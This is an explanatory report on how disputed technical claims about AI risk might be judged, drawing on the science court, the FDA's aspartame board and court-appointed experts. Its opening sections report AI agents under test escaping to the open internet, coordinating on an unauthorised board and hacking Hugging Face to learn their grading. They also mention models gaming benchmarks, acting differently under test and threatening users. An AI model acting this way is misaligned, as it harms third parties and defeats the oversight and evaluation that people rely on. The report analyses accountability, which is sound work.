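# Institutions for judging disputed technical claims about AI risk

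## What is disputed about AI risk, and why does no one settle it?

Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is, and much of the disagreement is about evidence, such as test results, incident logs and companies' accounts of their own safeguards. No institution has the standing to hear both sides and give a ruling that both would accept. Other fields have tried to build one. In the 1960s and 1970s, American scientists proposed a "science court", in which scientists would argue a disputed factual question before other scientists, who would rule on the facts but not on policy. Judges have appointed their own experts in lawsuits over medical products and have handed technical questions in patent and environmental cases to outside specialists. In one pollution lawsuit, the two sides jointly chose a panel of scientists.

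### One incident, several readings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. The agents got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million developers use, to look for information on how they would be graded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

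*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer chronology, assembled from OpenAI's disclosures. An internal team noticed message-board activity on 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that an intruder had administrator powers on the agents' message board, an internal software tool. OpenAI patched part of the problem and resumed the work on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

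Few people contest this outline. They contest what it is evidence of. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, had one reading in the headline, and Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* had the other. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor whom Live Science interviewed, blamed the humans: they rewarded only success, relaxed the usual security controls and underestimated the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that in some sense the AI did only what OpenAI told it to do, and draws the opposite conclusion, because "that's how misalignment was always going to work". (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its makers did not intend.)

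AI safety researchers and security practitioners mostly read the Hugging Face incident differently, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. The safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly, while the security practitioners saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely side with the security practitioners. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. Nguyen and colleagues blame management and warn that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company build its legal defence. OpenAI first treated the incident as primarily a security issue, but later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that models "resorting to misaligned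 strategies to solve hard tasks" had driven it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that even the company's full technical report misses the point, because OpenAI still thinks the problem is mostly prosaic.

Some of the dispute is about a word. Buckley and Astral Codex Ten agree on roughly what the agents did but disagree on whether to call it "rogue", and more logs would not settle that. Other disputed questions do have answers, such as whether known control methods would have stopped the break-in and whether models turn to forbidden methods more often as tasks get harder. Competent people with access to the logs and the models could make progress on both.

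### Five kinds of claim

Disputed claims about AI risk fall into five kinds:

- What a model can do. Example: it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, a danger threshold that the company wrote into its safety policy in 2024.
- How a model tends to behave. Example: OpenAI's statement that its models resort to misaligned strategies when tasks are hard.
- Whether safeguards suffice. Example: the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported.
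- What happened in an incident. Example: OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in.
- What future systems will do. Example: an Anthropic whistleblower said AI could "kill us all" by 2030, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang called such worries "made up", in the account of Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.

Claims about incidents are the closest to what courts handle every day, because incidents leave logs. Capability is easier to prove than to rule out, since a model may fail a test only because its testers did not get the best out of it. Anthropic met this problem in 2024. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a member of its stress-testing team conceded "significant under-elicitation" in its tests, but held that the model fell so far short of the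 danger thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result. An outside judge would want to see the size of that margin. Claims about behaviour have the added problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Forecasts are about events that have not happened yet, so there are no logs to check.

### Why the usual routes leave these claims open

Developers hold most of the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from four items: a report by OpenAI, a report by METR with Redwood Research, a Hugging Face blog post and a conference talk by OpenAI staff. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI picked the outside investigators and decided what they saw. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the public might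 have learned nothing. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that OpenAI apparently did not know its models had reached Hugging Face until Hugging Face described the breach, and that companies do not always report the incidents they do notice. Gaps in reporting predate AI agents. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on the causes, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

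Peer review does not settle these disputes, because reviewers judge what authors choose to submit and cannot order a company to hand anything over. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidential inversion": the more a claim matters, the less of it outsiders can check. For a standard image-recognition result, researchers publish the code, the trained model and the test set. For a "red-team" exercise, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, readers typically get a prose summary without the protocol. For a company's conclusion about systemic risk, Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as near zero. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim and then publish the material behind it, show it to a confidential panel,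 or weaken the claim. That rule would bind only people who submit papers to NeurIPS, and a developer can publish a risk report, its written argument about how dangerous a model is, without doing so. Review also takes months, and the whole Hugging Face affair, from the first warning sign to the published investigation, lasted three months.

Regulators can compel evidence, and a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. But a state attorney general's office does not usually employ people who can work through thousands of agent transcripts, and such people are scarce everywhere. METR is among the best-known third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test models or review safety claims. In the 2024 thread, one of its staff wrote that it could not promise thorough evaluations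 at short notice for all the top companies. There is also no agreed test to apply. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to use standardised evaluation protocols, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, found outside assessments "limited and non-standardised". *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the evaluators' independence as well as their science.

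### Judge the claims now, or gather evidence first?

Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' claims about loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned in training to game them.

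Anthropic's policy supports her point. Its first version tied one danger level to a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, and people in the LessWrong thread, including company staff, disagreed about whether the listed tasks were the threshold or only examples of it. The 2024 version replaced the percentage with a description of an entry-level researcher's work.

Cotra proposes producing far more evidence before anyone tries to certify anything. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish enough for readers to reach their own view. Rival companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the argument, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent. She admits that METR fell short of this because its Hugging Face report included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and the code.

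The opposing call came from inside a developer two years earlier. *The Checklist* (2024) is a personal essay by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, about what the company would have to get right. In a remark credited to him by a commenter in the LessWrong thread, Bowman wrote that Anthropic's most urgent safety problem beyond its direct reach was the need for respected outside organisations "that can play this adjudication role competently". He was discussing safety cases, reports that give evidence that a system is safe under stated circumstances. Anthropic's board has the final say on them. Bowman expected the board to decide reasonably, but thought it would be harder to give outsiders a reason to trust the process. He thought a good policy should reassure them even if the company put someone who thinks the danger is mostly nonsense in charge of carrying it out. The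 most obvious way to achieve this was to defer to outside bodies. People of every ideological camp would have to trust those bodies so much that a developer who avoided them would look suspicious. Anthropic could do little to create them, since a judge must be free of ties to the firms it judges.

Another Anthropic employee in the thread called third-party audit "a fabricated option", saying nobody could do it. The METR staff member replied that companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has since renewed the call for rigorous outside assessment.

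Cotra's objection is strong against a vague claim like "our safeguards are adequate", but much weaker against "OpenAI did not know of the break-in until Hugging Face announced it", which is precise enough to be shown false. Before hearing any evidence, a tribunal can also make vague claims somewhat more precise by requiring each side to state what it asserts.

### Facts and policy choices

The question "Is it safe enough?" combines a factual question about the size of a risk with a policy choice about whether to accept it. The factual answer does not depend on what anyone wants done about the risk, but the policy choice depends on how much risk people will accept, for what benefit, and who bears the loss. Suppose two officials agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping someone commit a serious attack. One could ban the model and the other allow it without either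 making a mistake about the facts.

Disputes about AI risk often mix technical questions with value judgments. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that new internal models are too powerful to use safely and accuse managers of putting the technological race first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Staff and managers may disagree about what the tests found, or about how much danger to accept for a lead over China, and a panel of scientists could help only with the first question. Some bodies already separate technical questions from policy. The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), with members from 30 countries, gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

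The separation is never complete, because someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a claim is accepted. The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is largely about this standard of proof. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues wrote that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

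Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented failure until it happens; the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They also recall that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. That comparison doesn't show that calls for more evidence about AI are wrong, since a self-serving demand can still be right. Their proposal that governments start with rules that bring evidence to light is harder to dismiss, and they list 15 aims for such rules.

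Sceptics do change their views when the evidence changes. In a 2024 book, Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless. By September 2026, they held that the evidence on AI-driven cyberattacks was less than certain but warranted urgent action.

### Who does what in a courtroom

Courts have long had to divide this labour. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in a US federal court, and the case depended on whether known controls would have stopped the agents. The judge would run the case, rule on the law and, if there were no jury, decide the facts. Each company would hire a party expert to testify on its behalf.

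A judge who could not reconcile the two experts would have other options. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge could appoint an expert whose findings go to both companies and whom both can question. A technical adviser would help the judge understand the evidence but would not normally testify, so the companies would have less chance to catch an error in the advice. A special master would do part of the court's work, such as hearing the technical evidence and recommending findings for the judge to adopt or reject.

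### What makes a ruling credible

A ruling on a disputed technical question is credible to the extent that it passes four tests:

- The authority with the power to decide, such as a judge or an agency, adopted it.
- It survived review, for instance by an appeal court.
- Later independent evidence agreed with it.
- The losing side acted on it, by paying, changing its practice or dropping the claim.

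A ruling can pass some of these tests and fail others. US appeal courts defer heavily to trial courts on questions of fact, so a mistaken finding can survive an appeal. Only agreement with later evidence tests whether a finding was true, and that evidence can take decades to arrive, while AI developers replace their models within months. Even a correct finding may do nothing to reduce the danger if the losing side ignores it.

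## What was the science court, and why was it never set up?

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, published the idea for a science court in the journal *Science* in 1967. He wanted to improve what he called mixed decisions, in which officials must act on unsettled science and make a political or moral choice at the same time. Governments usually asked a committee of scientists for advice. Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members had often already made up their minds and did not answer to the public, according to *Science Court* by the law professor Andrew Jurs (2010). He proposed to separate the scientific question from the political one, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the result. The article attracted little debate. In 1975, he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished scientists to act as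 judges.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had reached nearly the same idea in 1973 without knowing of Kantrowitz's article. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) is his first-hand account of what followed. Kantrowitz persuaded the Ford administration to set up a task force, became its chairman and brought Mazur onto it. Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but a journalist, Daniel Greenberg, coined "science court" in a mocking article in February 1976, and that name stuck. Mazur thinks the name did harm from the start because it made people think of Galileo's judges.

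In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to debate the task force's plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's best-known critic and ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial, and both candidates in the 1976 presidential election, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, had supported the principle. But when Carter replaced Ford, the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later gave the less charitable explanation that officials in Washington paid lip service to new procedures but would not help create "an institution that might not be easy to control".

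### How a hearing would have run

The plan changed a little during 1976. The task force published its version as *Science Court Experiment* (1976), and some details come from Jurs and from an earlier news item, Physics Today's *Advisory group recommends test of science court* (1976). The steps were these:

1. A government body that had to choose between conflicting scientific arguments would refer the question and pay for the hearing. For the first test, the task force wanted a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research.
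2. Interested groups would submit proposals to argue a side. The organisers would choose one "case manager" for each side, much as an agency chooses a contractor.
3. Scientific agencies would together choose the judges, at least three established scientists from fields next to the disputed one. Kantrowitz thought that specialists in the field itself would already have opinions. (In the spring version, the advocates would have chosen the judges.) A neutral referee would run the proceedings.
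4. Each case manager would submit a list of factual statements, and the judges would check that none contained a policy preference. The other side would accept or challenge each statement. The referee would try to resolve challenges by getting the two sides to agree on better wording.
5. The case managers would argue the remaining challenges at a public hearing, where they could call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The task force had not settled how much of this should be in writing. Kantrowitz wanted to avoid "the petty drama of verbal clashes" and planned to try different mixtures.
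6. The judges would publish the statements that both sides accepted, their findings on the challenged ones, and a list of points on which the evidence allowed no finding. They would recommend no policy, and their report would have no legal force.

Mazur thought the list of agreed facts was the task force's most important addition, because policymakers could use it even if the judges never heard the argument.

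### Farmers, utilities and a governor

The science court came closest to a full test in a dispute over a power line. In 1973 two utilities announced a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways, where it would be "unsightly", and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities proposed routes that cut diagonally across farmers' fields. The farmers were still protesting when Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff sorted their complaints into compensation, compliance with siting law, and health and safety, and thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the NSF said they were willing to pay for it.

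A mediator tried to get the two sides to agree on terms. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), the utilities and Governor Perpich wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider also whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, how it would affect farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge instead of scientists. He rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

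Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the protesters and published their account that August. The governor's office had said that health and safety were by far the main issues, but Casper and Wellstone thought the farmers objected above all to giving up their land without consent for a social need they doubted. In their account, the farmers talked about health partly because environmental impact statements gave them a place to raise it, and partly because an uncertain threat makes it easier to organise a protest. The farmers saw the proposed court as a forum for "only quite peripheral technical issues". Casper was hardly neutral, since he took up the farmers' cause and ran for lieutenant governor on it (his ticket won 20% of the primary vote). But the farmers' own terms support his reading, because they asked for a politician in place of the scientists,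 and they would have had little reason to do that if they mainly wanted to know whether the line would make them ill.

Kantrowitz denied that Minnesota had tested his idea, since no hearing took place. He thought the governor lacked the power to make people take part. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the same case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the dispute was still among scientists, but not once it had spread to the public.

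### Smaller trials

The federal energy agency did hold something like a science court in the spring of 1977. It had to decide which unconventional fusion reactor designs deserved more money, and its officials thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Each of the eleven designs had advocates, usually people who had helped develop it, and critics assigned to find its weak points. A panel then gave each design separate scores for its physics, the technology it would need, and how desirable the finished reactor would be. Unlike Kantrowitz's judges, many panelists came from the disputed field, plasma physics.

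James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased, though he said some critics had taken the job less seriously than others. He told Physics Today that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that critics sometimes changed their minds when an advocate produced convincing evidence. He valued the examination of each issue more than the scores. The agency planned to evaluate the best designs again in October 1978 and then pick one or two for experiments. The body with the power to decide was therefore using the results, which was not the case in Minnesota.

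Kantrowitz also claimed that the science court had succeeded in one case without holding a hearing. In early 1977 John Bailar, editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, proposed a science court on routine x-ray screening for breast cancer. Bailar reported that the possibility of a hearing was enough to make the professional societies agree on guidelines. This explanation rests on Bailar's account alone, and he had proposed the court himself.

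The later trials took place in universities. At Dartmouth College, Kantrowitz and the political scientist Roger Masters ran adversary procedures on whether the "Star Wars" missile defence system could work. Kantrowitz held a similar hearing at Berkeley on the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. According to Mazur, these sessions went well and followed the manners of a college seminar, with a ban on discussing policy. Most of the students, professors and members of the public who attended apparently found the sessions educational. But no official was waiting for the answer, so the sessions could not show whether a government would adopt a ruling or whether the losing side would act on it.

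### The aspartame board

Among bodies with power over the outcome, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to Kantrowitz's design. In July 1974 it approved aspartame, a sweetener made by G. D. Searle. John Olney, a medical researcher who had studied the toxic effects of amino acids on animals' brains, objected, as did the lawyer James Turner and his consumer group. They waived their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a public board of inquiry of three outside scientists, a procedure the agency had never used before. Then an audit raised doubts about Searle's animal studies, and the FDA suspended its approval in December 1975. Checking 15 key studies took more than two years. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) gives this history and reports that the checkers found all 15 authentic.

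Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods all nominated candidates for the board. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. The board had to decide whether aspartame could contribute to brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal disorders, whether it could cause brain tumours in rats, and whether the FDA should allow it in food and, if so, with what labels. The last question went against Kantrowitz's main rule, because scientists had to address the regulatory decision as well as the facts.

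The board heard three days of testimony in January and February 1980 and ruled on 1 October. It sided with Searle and the Bureau of Foods on brain damage. A 60-kilogram adult would have to swallow about 600 aspartame tablets at one sitting to reach even the lower danger level set for pregnant women. But the board agreed with Olney that the rat studies did not rule out a risk of tumours and even suggested one. It withdrew aspartame's approval until Searle had done more animal tests.

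Under FDA rules this was only an initial decision, and in July 1981 the new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, reversed it. He accepted the board's conclusions on brain damage. On tumours, he disagreed mainly about how often brain tumours appear in untreated rats of the strain Searle used. The board relied on published studies, in which the rate was below 1%, but in Searle's control groups, which received no aspartame, it was about 2% (7 of 356 rats). The board thought the gap so large that Searle's main studies could not be adequate evidence of safety. Hayes noted that the National Cancer Institute had found tumours in 2.2% of 368 untreated rats of the same strain from the same supplier. If about 2% was normal, the sensible comparison was between treated and untreated rats in the same study.

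Everyone agreed that one of Searle's two main studies showed no effect on that comparison. In the other, the board saw signs that tumours became more common with higher doses and appeared earlier. Hayes replied that the first pattern depended largely on a single, unusual, very early tumour, and the second partly on factual errors. He also cited a Japanese rat study that was added to the record after the board had ruled. He admitted that the participants in the hearing had had no chance to criticise it, which is a weakness in a decision that overturned a public hearing.

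Hayes's advisers were split. UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on the six-person team advising him thought Searle had not proved safety with "reasonable certainty", the legal standard. One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. Hayes was a pharmacologist who had been in office for less than three months. GAO, Congress's auditor, later reviewed the approval and found no evidence that anyone had pressured him (*Food and Drug Administration*). The law placed the burden of proof on Searle, so a scientist could think that aspartame was probably harmless and still vote against it. That makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement was about the rat data and how much was about what counts as reasonable certainty.

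The board also made a simple factual mistake. To put the dose in perspective, it cited the amount of phenylalanine, one of aspartame's two amino acids, in a hamburger, using a figure of 4,000 milligrams from one of Searle's witnesses. Hayes calculated about 1,150 milligrams from reference tables. The error did not affect the result, but the three expert judges had accepted a figure that anyone could have checked.

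The FDA used the procedure only once more in the next few years, in 1983, for the contraceptive Depo-Provera. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, reviewed both cases, and its *Statement #11* (1985) recommended more experiments with the procedure. A study the Conference had commissioned attributed much of the cost and delay to poor management. The Conference suggested appointing the chair at the start, giving the board more administrative help, separating the science from the policy as far as possible, and letting the board speak directly to the agency's head when delivering its decision.

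### Objections and replies

Barry Casper attacked the plan in *Science* in 1976, before he became involved in Minnesota. He said that nobody can choose the important questions without making political judgments, and that facts matter to the public only alongside other considerations. Mazur calls the first point a red herring. He argues that a referee needs to remove only the blatant policy preferences that lead opponents to report different "facts", and that values both sides share do no damage.

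Mazur had tried this on another power-line dispute, in New York State. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the exercise. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, researchers at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, believed that the electromagnetic fields around the lines might be dangerous, and four other experts did not. Mazur, as referee, carried written statements between the two sides. Marino and Becker first claimed that the fields "can cause biological effects" in people. Their opponents objected that nobody could refute this without proving that the fields had no effect of any kind. Their second version said that people exposed to a specified 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in their growth, stress, heart and nervous function, and behaviour, and listed ways to measure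 each.

Two of the four experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third said it was still "almost impossible to judge" and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one opponent believed weak fields could have no biological effects, but he told Mazur he did not believe this. This is good evidence that a referee can get testable claims out of hostile experts, although the published account comes from the referee and only one of the sides. The exchange does not address Barry Casper's complaint about who chooses the questions.

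Other critics disliked the courtroom format. The law professor Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings were fair but bad at finding the truth. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) uses the sociology of science to explain why. The studies that regulators use are often unpublished and cross several disciplines, so there are few agreed standards for judging them. If the parties have money or ideology at stake, they can pick apart each other's assumptions until no consensus remains. Jasanoff expects negotiation to work better, and compares the aspartame board with a panel that reviewed sulphites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions. That panel held an informal public meeting, changed its mind about warning labels and recommended banning sulphites from some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody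 seriously opposed the decision.

The comparison is suggestive, but sulphites were an easier case because doctors had reported deaths, whereas the argument over aspartame was about a few tumours in rats. Jasanoff also faults the aspartame board for keeping the science too far from the decision, while the Administrative Conference wanted more separation between the two. Formally, the board had less separation than she suggests, since the FDA had asked it directly whether to allow the product.

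In Mazur's experience, advocacy reduced disagreement. In every trial he knew of, the experts had misunderstood one another, and once they had to answer point by point, few factual disputes were left. The fusion critics who changed their minds fit this pattern, though they had no client to defend, as a company's paid experts would. The Federation of American Scientists also held a science court, to help the World Bank with a policy on global warming, but a participant wrote in The Scientist's *Science Court* that its litigious, adversarial nature had left him much discouraged.

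Other critics feared the court would have too much authority. The biologist Barry Commoner called it "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science", and Dorothy Nelkin, who studied scientific controversies, expected the public to hear the verdict and miss the qualifications. Some thought researchers with minority views would lose their funding. The task force had tried to guard against excessive authority by having the judges list the points on which they could make no finding. In the aspartame case, a panel of three scientists turned out to have too little authority. They ruled unanimously after a public hearing, but their decision on tumours stood for less than ten months.

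Mazur later concluded that the court didn't need judges. In his trials, existing data couldn't settle any of the points still in dispute at the end, so a panel would only have reported that the answers were unknown. He would have kept the referee and published two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed ones. The aspartame case counts against him to some extent, because experts disagreed about which data on the background tumour rate to trust, and someone had to decide.

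In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler described a version of the science court that kept the judges. He called it a fact forum. Each side would list the facts it considered most important, in order, and a referee would work down the lists looking for wording that both sides could accept. A technical panel would then write opinions on any remaining disputes, without recommending a policy. This is close to the task force's plan of ten years earlier, except that the sides rank their facts.

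The aspartame case also shows how much the outcome depends on which questions the board is asked. Olney's original objection was about brain damage, and he lost on that question. He raised the tumour question later, while the parties were still settling the issues for the hearing. The Bureau of Foods disagreed with his assessment, but the commissioner, Donald Kennedy, who had served on Kantrowitz's task force, added the question anyway. It was the only question on which the board ruled against Searle. If Kennedy had refused, the same three scientists would have heard a case about brain damage alone and found for the company.

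Kantrowitz responded to the framing problem by saying that the public debate could be as broad as people liked, provided the science court dealt only with its factual basis. He also expected the first case to be one in which both sides wanted to be heard. That leaves out disputes like the one in Minnesota, where each side wanted a different question considered.

### Who would agree to take part?

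Mazur noticed that in every trial the side losing the political fight was eager to take part and the winning side had to be pushed. The winners had little to gain from a hearing and something to lose. In New York, the experts who thought the power lines were safe helped improve the list of claims and then refused to debate them. One said a hearing might lend Marino's arguments "scientific credence" they did not deserve. Another worried that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the electricity supply. Mazur concluded that such disputes are mainly political, and by 1993 he thought science courts belonged in universities.

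The fusion review and the aspartame hearing went ahead because the agencies that ran them controlled something the participants needed. The energy agency had research money to give out, and Searle could not sell aspartame without the FDA's permission. Perpich could only offer the farmers a hearing on a question they cared little about, and Mazur had nothing to offer the New York experts.

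## What happened when judges appointed their own scientists?

Judges have one advantage over the organisers of a science court. The two sides are already in the courtroom, and neither can simply refuse to take part. A US federal judge who cannot rely on the parties' experts can appoint another under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which dates from 1975. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, gives the rule's text and the procedure it lays down:

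1. The judge or either side proposes an appointment. The judge may ask both sides for names but can choose someone else, and the expert must agree to serve.
2. The judge tells the expert what to do, either in writing or at a conference that both sides can attend.
3. The expert tells both sides of any findings.
4. Either side can take the expert's deposition, which means questioning the expert under oath before the trial. Either side or the judge can then call the expert to testify, and both sides can cross-examine.
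5. In most civil cases the parties pay, in whatever shares the judge decides.

Each side can still call its own experts, and the current Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the additional one.

Judges appoint technical advisers under their general authority to run their own cases, without using Rule 706. The parties can question an adviser only if the judge allows it. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeals court approved an adviser whom the trial judge had appointed without notifying the parties.

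### How often judges used the rule

The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges to learn why such appointments were so rare (Cecil and Willging 1993, *Court-Appointed Experts*). Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so only once. Cecil and Willging estimated that these judges had made about 225 appointments. For comparison, federal courts ended 9,263 civil cases during or after a trial in a single year, 1989–90.

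Few judges disliked the idea. Of those who answered a second question, 87% thought that an appointed expert could help in some kinds of case, most often patent cases. The researchers then asked 81 judges why they and their colleagues hardly ever appointed one. Some gave several reasons:

- 50 saw it as an extraordinary step, suited only to unusual cases.
- 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which each side is responsible for presenting its own evidence.
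- 14 mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert.
- 14 mentioned the problem of paying one.
- 13 said judges often discover the need too late, on the eve of the trial.
- 11 said judges knew little about the procedure.

The parties themselves suggested appointing an expert in only 7 of the 61 cases for which judges answered a question about this. Payment is awkward because one side usually has to pay for testimony that hurts it, which one judge called "a bitter pill". If one side has no money, the judge can make the other pay the full fee, but most judges were unwilling to do that.

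Judges who decided to appoint an expert rarely had trouble finding one, but their methods are not reassuring. In 41 of 66 appointments the judge chose an expert whom neither side had suggested, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Some judges appointed friends, and one took suggestions from his wife, who worked in the relevant field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this did any harm, but warned that people a judge met while practising law may share the outlook of the judge's former clients.

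Outcomes nearly always matched the appointed expert's view. When Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's view, only 2 of 58 said no. In a series of asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert 13 times out of 16 about whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease. These figures don't show that the experts were right, and they probably exaggerate the experts' influence. Many of the judges said other evidence had mattered as much or more. Judges also tend to appoint an expert when the parties' experts disagree and are equally convincing, or when one side has no expert, and in those cases any further opinion is likely to decide the issue.

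In one case the court's expert recommended tests that settled the dispute. Opponents of a new school for disabled children said the site lay on an earthquake fault, and distinguished experts on the two sides contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled against the opponents for failing to prove their claim, but he thought this unfair because the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have proved it. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed the expert. The recommended tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let the building go ahead.

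### The breast implant lawsuits

The most ambitious appointments came in the 1990s, when tens of thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many said that silicone had leaked into their bodies and caused systemic disease, meaning disease beyond the breast. Some had recognised connective tissue diseases such as lupus. Others had what their lawyers called atypical connective tissue disease, a collection of symptoms also common among people without implants. The central question was general causation, or whether silicone implants can cause such diseases at all.

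Neutral evidence on the implants was scarce from the start. The only three scientific experts who testified at congressional hearings around 1990 were also paid witnesses for women suing the manufacturers, according to *Health Law* (2010). In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that federal judges must act as "gatekeepers" and check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before a jury hears it. Judges with no scientific training now had to assess toxicology and epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

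Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, was in charge of preparing all the federal implant cases for trial. In January 1996 he sent about 70 of them back to Oregon, where Judge Robert Jones took them over. Both judges appointed panels of scientists that year, and the Federal Judicial Center studied the results. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, interviewed most of the people involved and give these figures:

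| | Oregon (*Hall v. Baxter*) | National litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | about 70 | about 27,000 |
| Scientists' role | technical advisers to one judge | court-appointed experts under Rule 706 |
| Their task | assess the plaintiffs' experts | review the research on general causation |
| Main product | four separate reports | videotaped testimony for trials across the country |
| Time | 4 months | 3 years |
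| Cost of the panel | $76,000 | $940,000 |
| Cost of the panel's own lawyers | none | $1.16 million |
| Who paid | the parties | the courts paid $734,000, the parties the rest |

The national panel cost far more than Oregon's but served far more people. Including its lawyers' fees, it cost roughly $80 per case, compared with about $1,100 in Oregon.

### Oregon: four advisers and a judge's cousin

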